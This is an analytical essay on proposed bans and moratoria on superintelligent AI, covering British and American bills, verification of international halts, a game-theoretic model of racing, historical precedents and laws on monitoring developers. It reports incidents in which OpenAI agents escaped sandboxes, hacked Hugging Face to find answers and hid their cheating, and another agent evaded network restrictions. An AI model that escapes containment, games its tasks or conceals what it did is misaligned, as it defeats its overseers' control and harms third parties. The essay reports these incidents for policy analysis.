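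Under the draft law, an individual who develops superintelligence or automates AI research could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court must also order the forfeiture of the models, data and hardware involved, and normally their destruction, since a fine alone would leave a dangerous model in existence. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability by accident would have a strong reason to hide it because the penalties are so severe. The draft therefore requires the government to create a self-reporting scheme that protects people who took the prescribed measures. But the offences would take effect after three months, while the government would have six months to set up the scheme.

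The government has declined to back the bill. It does not consider a ban the "right approach" but is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. Sobel hopes this one will still force ministers to confront the threat, and belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules for the most powerful AI.

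### The American bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They introduced it on 23 September with a narrower definition of superintelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text covers AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

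A model that beats people at 30 out of 100 cognitive tasks, equals them at 40 and does worse at the other 30 would probably meet the early definition, because it matches or exceeds people at 70 tasks. It would not meet the later one, because it beats them at only 30. Whether a model qualifies also depends on who chooses the tasks and whether "human" means an average adult or a leading specialist.

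The bill combines the ban with a moratorium. It would immediately stop work on advanced AI, which, according to Stan, means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. The threshold is low by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The condition for ending the pause is also a poor measure of safety. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and a department under pressure from industry could end it by issuing weak rules.

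According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to monitor. Which reading is right matters a great deal, because today's models already show some of these traits.

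Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Courts could dissolve companies under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors' summary applies these penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. That wording suggests a deliberate breach, so it may not cover careless developers, whom the British recklessness offence is meant to catch.

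Several employees of AI companies support the bill, but Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump opposes international control of AI and describes its development as a race. Some campaigners for AI safety also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

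### Whom the bills would catch and whom they would miss

Whether current models beat humans at "most" tasks, as the American definition requires, depends on which tasks are counted. They have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve, but they also fail at a good deal of ordinary professional work. Ganglani thinks that no current model comes close to the definition, because the best ones still fail tasks that a competent intern can do, but a model can fail some simple tasks and still beat people at most others. Under the early wording, with "match or exceed" and "a broad range", today's best models would probably have been illegal.

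Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This objection is strongest against the list of precursor characteristics, which might already cover the models that companies released in 2025 without being able to rule out a biological weapons risk. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. If the bill bans every system with such traits, it bans the models behind products that hundreds of millions of people use. The objection is much weaker if regulators would only use the list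 to decide what to look for.

Those agents would not clearly be superintelligent under the British definition, since breaking into a company is far from overpowering a state. But they showed they could attack computer systems, which is a precursor skill. If a developer's next model were materially better at this, a court would presume that the developer took a substantial risk. Programming skill carries over to hacking, so this presumption could apply to nearly every frontier developer working in Britain. A conviction would still require proof that the developer acted unreasonably.

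At the leading laboratories, AI already writes most of the code. Under the British draft, this is not automated research as long as people choose the designs and approve each important stage. A laboratory breaks the rule if it sets out to let its agents choose experiments, run them and plan the next ones without approval. For precursor skills, the draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but its rule on automated research has no such exclusion. This leaves a loophole, because a laboratory might stay within the law if a researcher approved plans without reading them.

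The table applies both bills to five cases, using ControlAI's draft for the British one.

| Case | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital reads scans with an existing AI tool | Lawful | Lawful |
| A security firm trains AI to break into clients' networks so that they can fix weaknesses | Probably an offence, because the firm is deliberately improving a precursor skill and good intentions are no defence | Lawful below 10²⁵ operations, unless the model has a forbidden precursor characteristic |
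| A frontier laboratory's agents plan and run research without approval | An offence, with up to life in prison | Halted during the pause if the model is above the threshold |
| A developer finds a way to train a dangerous model with little computing power | An offence if the developer was reckless | Outside the pause, though the ban still applies to superintelligence |
| A company trains a model entirely abroad | No offence in the training, though operating superintelligence in Britain is one | Outside American control without an international agreement |

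A ban can restrict legitimate work, such as the security firm's, because companies need these tools to defend themselves against attackers. The British bill would also affect developers unevenly. It treats an activity as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in Britain, so Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, would be much more exposed than its Californian rivals.

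### What a ban can do without verification

Both bills direct their governments to seek an international ban. The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent for such a treaty. It opened for signature in 1972 and now binds almost every state, although nobody checks compliance. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. Drafters of an AI treaty would face the same difficulty, since one training run can make a model better at answering questions about both medicine and poisons.

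The Biological Weapons Convention made biological weapons illegitimate, and no government now openly claims a right to them. Members must also prohibit them under national law, which police and prosecutors can enforce. But the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing. When anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

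An unverified ban on superintelligence would probably stop developers who work in the open, such as large companies that publish their results and answer to shareholders, but a secret state programme could continue. The temptation to cheat might be stronger than it was under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Many military officers then considered germs unreliable weapons, whereas Trump has said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Cheating could also do more damage. The Soviet Union broke the convention for two decades without starting a biological war, but if superintelligence is as hard to control as supporters of a ban believe, one successful violation could cause the catastrophe that the treaty was meant to prevent. A global ban would therefore need verification between states much more than the convention did.

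### The case for and against a ban

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, argues that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so governments should prevent anyone from building it for 20 years while they develop the institutions and science to manage it. It also proposes banning AI systems that improve other AI systems, an idea that reappears in the British bill. Some people in the industry share the paper's premise about control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making sure it acts as people intend.

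Even if that is right, the ban need not be permanent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Such a moratorium would address the same worry without committing future governments to a ban they might have no reason to keep.

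The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued in 2023 that debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. On this view, lawmakers who regulate a machine that nobody knows how to build will probably regulate the wrong one. The claim that the debate is premature is now harder to defend, because AI agents have since broken into a company's systems and concealed what they were doing, whether or not they meet his test. The worry about regulating the wrong machine is still reasonable. For example, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations suits models that need enormous computing power but would miss a more efficient design. The British draft partly allows for this by letting ministers add new precursors through regulations.

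Opponents also argue that a ban would forgo benefits such as new medicines. Sobel accepts that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" but regards superintelligence as a different kind of thing, which would act for itself and resist attempts to shut it down. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would affect only the part of AI research that relies on very large language models. These replies work for a ban limited to superintelligence, since people could go on building specialised tools. They work less well for the rules on precursors, which could stop research on useful models that are nowhere near superintelligent.

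The objection that development would move abroad is stronger against a British ban than an American one. A British ban could drive out researchers while doing little to slow the leading American laboratories. ControlAI presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement, so its value depends largely on whether other countries follow. An American ban would bind most of the leading developers. Trump fears losing the race to China, but also says that the United States is ahead "by a lot". If so, the country could halt development for a while without falling behind, and use the time to negotiate. That argument supports a temporary halt better than a permanent ban, because the American lead would eventually run out.

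Some campaigners have gone to court to stop frontier AI development. Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. A court order would not need a majority in Congress, but it would normally bind only the companies in the case, so their competitors could continue. The judge would also have to decide which models were advanced enough to stop.

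## An international moratorium on frontier AI development

Countries that fear falling behind if they stop development alone could agree on an international moratorium. A moratorium needs less justification than a permanent prohibition because it sets the conditions for resuming work. How well it works depends on which activities it stops, how much computing power a project must use to be covered, which countries join, what ends the moratorium, and who decides that it has ended.

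### The design of a halt

A moratorium usually stops the training of new models. Developers could still refine finished models and run more copies of them, so AI might keep improving for a while. A stricter version would also restrict those activities, or forbid laboratories to use their newest models in their own research. Another approach is to stop making advanced AI chips, as described in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that favours a halt. Only a few dozen factories can make such chips, and rival states could easily check that those factories had stopped, but chips already in data centres would keep working.

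A moratorium can exempt ordinary AI work by applying only above a computing threshold. Drafters use the amount of computation because developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities become clear only later. The American bill to ban superintelligence sets the threshold for its pause at 10²⁵ operations. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, would take about 290,000 days to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take about a month. Few hospitals or small companies would come near this threshold, but every frontier developer would exceed it.

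The halt would have to include the United States and China, where most frontier developers work. It would be much easier to enforce with the help of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which supplies the machines for printing them. Other states would matter more the longer the halt lasted, because developers could move there.

A moratorium that ends on a fixed date is simple to end, but one that ends when a condition is met needs someone to judge whether it has been. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 sets conditions of scientific agreement and public support but doesn't specify who would decide that they have been met, so one government could declare that they have while another denies it. A treaty could give the decision to a council of its members. If each member had a veto, one state could prolong the halt indefinitely. Under majority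 voting, a state that lost the vote might leave the treaty.

The same institute organised the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and for governments to step in if the laboratories did not agree quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have studied those dangers in them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now, since current models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. This is a good argument about technical research but a weaker one about politics, because governments could have spent six months in 2023 drafting laws and training inspectors.

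*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would apply only in the United States at first, but a treaty could adopt its two kinds of halt. The first depends on test results. According to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, the law would block the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety, and government or licensed testers could stop both releases and internal training. The second is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build the next one.

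| Proposal | What stops | Where the line lies | What ends the halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No figure | Scientific agreement on safety and strong public support | Nobody named |
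| Amodei's capability thresholds, November 2026 | Training or deployment | Dangerous abilities without matching safety | Safety catches up | Government or licensed testers |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve its successors | A model much more capable than the last | Perhaps 60 to 90 days pass | The legislature that sets the period |
| Chip production moratorium, 2025 | Manufacture of new AI chips | The most advanced chips | No set condition | The states that join |

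### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. People still direct this work, but AI is speeding it up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

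If each new model could produce its successor in 30 days, a laboratory could go through about 12 generations in a year. A 14-day wait before each model started work would reduce that to about eight, and a 90-day wait to three. The wait therefore matters most if self-improvement becomes very fast, and has little effect while a generation takes many months. Research would slow down less than these figures suggest, because the laboratory could keep using its previous model during the wait.

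Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, though it may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which gave staff time to secure the company's models and improve their alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That competition probably explains why Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone.

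Amodei does not regard any of this as a moratorium. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks careful developers can build it safely. He objects to halting all AI development, but a compulsory wait still halts one activity until a set date.

### How states could check on one another

A state will hesitate to stop if it cannot tell whether its rivals have stopped too. Verification would take four steps.

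Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. Manufacturers and distributors can report where they send them, and Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to this in July 2025. Records of past sales also matter, because a state could use chips it bought before the agreement. Chips that report their own location would be much easier to track, but Barnett and colleagues gave this technology their lowest rating, meaning it lacked even a working prototype. They want governments to start tracking chips soon, because a halt would become harder to arrange as the hardware spread.

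Each developer would then declare where and when its large training runs would take place and how much computing they would need. Inspectors could compare these declarations with each data centre's capacity. For example, a centre with 20,000 chips has 600,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If declared work accounted for half of them, the other 300,000 would be enough for a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations. The gap would justify an inspection but would not prove a breach, because the operator might have left the chips idle or rented them to thousands of small customers.

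The third step is inspection. Barnett and colleagues rate both periodic visits and continuous monitoring of data centres as technically ready. Visits alone would miss a lot, because a centre with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in three days. Large centres would need permanent inspectors, tamper-resistant cameras or meters that recorded activity continuously. Software that reports what the chips are doing would be less intrusive but easier to evade, and Barnett and colleagues gave it their lowest rating. The tools that work today therefore require states to admit foreigners to buildings that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. Whistleblowers and spies could provide information about some of the places that inspectors never see.

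Finally, the other states have to respond to a breach. They could demand an explanation, insist that the offender switch off the data centre, stop selling it chips, or resume training themselves. Barnett and colleagues also discuss a strategy, proposed by other researchers, in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Sabotage would be risky if the evidence were ambiguous, since a state that had only failed to declare a weather model might regard it as an act of war. A treaty would need deadlines short enough to catch a three-day training run but long enough for the accused state to answer.

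More efficient training methods could undo much of this. If a new method reached the same ability with a tenth of the computing, training would take only 29,000 chip-days, which 100 chips could complete in under ten months. Inspectors can find a building with 10,000 chips by its size and electricity use, but 100 chips fit in an ordinary office. The states would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, bringing in more universities and small companies each time, and might eventually have to control personal computers, for which no working system exists. They could instead restrict research into more efficient methods. Barnett and colleagues think that most plans for a halt may need such limits, but governments would then have to police research as well as hardware. A halt that relies on counting chips is therefore likely to work better for a few years than for a few decades.

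### When a halt is in a state's own interest

Even with good verification, a state might prefer to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to argue that a state would prefer this only under some conditions. Critics of a moratorium often assume instead that a state would always race, because stopping would give the other side an advantage.

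Their model has two states, each of which chooses to pause or to race towards superintelligence. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so when *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost *C*. A winner that paused always keeps control, while one that raced keeps it with probability *s*, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85 based on expert surveys.

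If *p* is a state's chance of winning, *a* its own level of safety and *b* its rival's, its expected payoff is:

*p* × [*a* − (1 − *a*)*C*] + (1 − *p*) × [*b*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *b*)*C*]

Racing makes a state more likely to win against a rival that pauses. The size of this gain depends on σ, which stands for uncertainty about the technology. The less certain anyone is about how to build superintelligence, the less a head start helps. When the rival is pausing, a state does best to pause as well if:

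*C* ≥ *W* × *q* × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) / (1 − *s*) − 1

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both follow the same policy, which is 0.5 for two equally capable states. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.59. Each state will then keep to a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If its rival races, a state still does better by pausing only when *C* is above about 8.86.

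The table applies the payoff formula to three values of *C*, with the other numbers unchanged. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | I race, rival pauses | I pause, rival races | Both race | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race, though both would be better off pausing |
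| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races otherwise |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

Verification matters most in the middle row, where neither state wants to cheat but each would race if it thought the other was racing. When *C* is 1, a promise is useless without penalties, because each state gains by cheating. Sharing the benefits of AI would also help. If the loser still received 30% of the winner's payoff (*W* = 0.7), the threshold for a stable mutual pause would fall from 1.59 to 0.81.

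In the model, a state that is ahead has more reason to pause than its rival. A state with an 88% chance of winning an equal contest should pause once *C* exceeds about 1.35, even if its rival races, because it would probably still win. The state that is behind should pause only if *C* exceeds about 3.56. President Trump gives the United States' lead over China as a reason not to slow down, but if the lead is as large as he says, the model implies that China would be harder to persuade than the United States.

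Several of the model's assumptions favour a halt. If both states pause, one of them still wins, safely and without delay, so "pause" in the model means careful development. A real moratorium would postpone the prize, and if the delay halved its value to each state, the threshold would rise from 1.59 to about 3.63. The assumed 15% risk of disaster matters even more. A leader who put the risk at 1%, but expected racing to give the same head start, would pause alongside a rival only if *C* were at least about 38. Whether a halt is in a state's interest therefore depends on how likely a disaster is, which experts disagree about, as well as how bad it would be.

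Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that their model simplifies by having states choose only once, whereas real governments could watch each other and change course. They expect that adding more states would make a pause less stable. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a stable moratorium more likely. They cite the open letters, opinion polls, the new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share test results. This evidence shows growing concern among researchers and the public, but it is less convincing about governments, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

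### Two earlier moratoria

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, soon after talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. They had no treaty and no inspectors. France stayed outside the arrangement and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests, including the largest human-made explosion ever, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had probably started preparing while the halt was still in force.

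The halt did last for almost three years, and the talks continued after it collapsed. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from its fallout, but telling a small underground test from an earthquake was much harder. A training run is more like an underground test in this respect. As the Soviet preparations suggest, a state could also keep to a halt on AI development while stockpiling chips for the day it ended.

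The second precedent is the American government's pause on "gain-of-function" research. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to transmit in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. Advisers assessed the risks during the pause. On 19 December 2017 the government lifted it and began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them.

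This pause ended with a new procedure in place, which is what supporters of an AI moratorium hope for. It was easy to enforce because the government was paying for the work and could stop, but it did not bind private or foreign laboratories. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so a government would have to forbid the work by law. Exemptions allowed almost half the projects to continue, presumably because officials judged them valuable for public health. A halt to AI training would bring requests for exemptions from medical researchers and the armed forces.

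### When OpenAI stopped itself

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated computing environment for tests. The pause lasted two weeks. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), the company also moved resources towards safety.

On 20 September an AI agent got around the network restrictions in another training environment and reached an outside chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its latest models, but ChatGPT and the service other companies use to access its models ran as normal. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026,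 *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

The pauses show that a developer can halt experimental work quickly without cutting off its customers, which weakens the claim that any halt would throw the economy into disorder. They also led to changes at OpenAI, which by November was training its models without an internet connection and had built a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

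But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what condition it had to meet before resuming, and whether it had met that condition. The second escape came only about a month after the first pause began, so two weeks had not been enough to solve the problem. OpenAI has since proposed a more demanding condition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by rewards. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a full safety case, an evidence-based argument like those aviation regulators expect. If an outside body had to approve the documentation, a developer could no longer decide on its own to resume training.

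A halt by one company also does little to stop the others. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. So governments may have to act even if every company is willing to stop.

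### Objections and replies in the House of Lords

Britain's upper house debated an international moratorium on superintelligence on 29 January 2026, at the request of the Labour peer Lord Hunt. Members raised most of the usual objections (Hansard, 2026). Lord Tarassenko thought that a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also wanted the government to consider legally requiring developers to submit their models for testing. Lord Markham, a Conservative, doubted that a moratorium could be enforced because North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they require enormous facilities that other countries can observe. He argued that superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide.

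This is not yet true of frontier training, which takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A terrorist group could hardly obtain these unnoticed. But Markham's worry becomes more realistic as training gets cheaper. States also have far more places to hide a data centre than terrorist groups do.

Hunt replied that countries had reached agreements in equally difficult times, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Over 98% of states have ratified it, and unlike the convention on biological weapons, it has inspectors. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Hunt granted that such treaties were imperfect but thought they had made the world safer. That is enough to defend a treaty when one breach kills hundreds of people, but it is a weaker defence of a moratorium, whose supporters believe that a single breach involving superintelligence might be catastrophic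 for everyone.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, preferred the comparison with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The last countries did not join until 2009, rather than within two years as he said. The protocol is still a useful model because it restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. States in an AI moratorium could likewise refuse to sell chips to those that stayed out. One difference is that industry soon found substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, whereas nothing obvious would replace a more powerful general-purpose model.

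Markham also expected whoever reached superintelligence first to take everything, and he did not want the West to restrict itself while North Korea or al-Qaeda continued. This is a strong objection to a one-sided halt, but Hunt was asking for an international one, and Baroness Foster wanted "verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations". In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause can be stable even when the winner takes everything, if both sides are sufficiently afraid of losing control. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term because Trump would probably obstruct it.

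A further objection, which none of the peers mentioned, is that progress might leap ahead when a halt ended. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years. If chip factories kept working during a two-year halt to training, developers could restart with ten times the computing power and two years of untried ideas. The first new models might then be much more capable than any tested before, and society would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady. A treaty could reduce this jump by limiting chip production as well as training, or by raising the computing threshold in stages, perhaps doubling it every six months and requiring tests at each stage. A jump may also do less harm if researchers have used the halt to find better ways of controlling AI. The objection is most serious for a halt that stops only training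 and ends all at once.

Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not commit to seeking a moratorium. She said that Britain regulates most AI at the point of use, that its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that being competitive in AI would keep the country safest. Clement-Jones had already argued that rules on use would fail against superintelligence, since regulators could not control something more intelligent than they were.

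### Who would agree to a halt

Support is widest outside government. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, and Foster told the Lords that 800 prominent figures and over 100,000 others had backed the 2025 statement. Polling by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. However, respondents give up nothing by answering a poll question about safety, and support might fall if a halt delayed a medicine or lowered the value of people's pensions.

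In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories asked governments to prepare the means of slowing down, a less definite request than an immediate halt and an easier one to support.

Laboratory leaders mostly make their support conditional on what others do. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. These statements fit the middle row of the table, where each side would stop if it could rely on the others, but they commit the leaders to little while nobody expects the condition to be met. Karpf (2026),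 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead might well benefit from rules that kept every company in its current position.

Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow its rival, such as limits on chip exports, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) but thinks that even Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is "woefully inadequate". Amodei estimates that the US lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a one-year halt by the United States alone could erase it.

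The American government rejects a halt. Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. A few days later he and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on safety controls, audits and board oversight, but it creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

China's government has called for international cooperation on AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a new global organisation to promote it. But Chinese companies continue to invest in AI. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, they agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.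 A hotline would be useful under a moratorium because a state could ask about a suspicious data centre before accusing anyone of a breach. The hotline does not oblige either country to stop training or to admit the other's inspectors.

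## Regular monitoring of AI developers and models

Monitoring lets developers keep working, so it reduces a threat only if somebody uses the information it produces. Someone must measure something about a model or its developer, someone entitled to the result must receive it, someone must judge what it means, and someone with authority must act on it. If any of these steps fails, the others are useless. For example, a developer might discover that its new model can break into hospital networks, report this to an agency whose staff do not understand the test, and then release the model.

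### What developers measure and report

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure because a developer has to plan it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that the model will reach it, so the Commission can hear about a model while it is still experimental. American developers had a similar duty until Trump revoked Biden's executive order in 2025. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that regulators cannot observe a developer's capabilities directly, so they act on public signals, incident reports and news coverage.

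Figures on computing use show who is building a large model but give little information about what the model can do. Capability tests are meant to measure this. In one test, MirrorCode, AI agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

Developers run most capability tests themselves, and the law increasingly requires these tests. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and California makes large developers publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* (Gerundino, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 988 services had completed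 the official filing by 30 June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, but it depends on developers' cooperation.

Tests at release go out of date as users connect a model to new tools, so regulators need later tests as well. These are getting harder to design. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that newer models are harder to oversee in general.

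Tests at release also miss what happens inside the laboratory. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used by a developer's staff might also tamper with its successor long before either is released.

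California is unusual in requiring large developers to report on their internal use of AI models. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Apart from this requirement, outsiders rely on voluntary arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents used inside their companies. The study covered one month, and any of the four companies could decline to take part in the next one.

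### Laws on reporting incidents

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act all require developers to report serious incidents. The table shows the status of each law as of December 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
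| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
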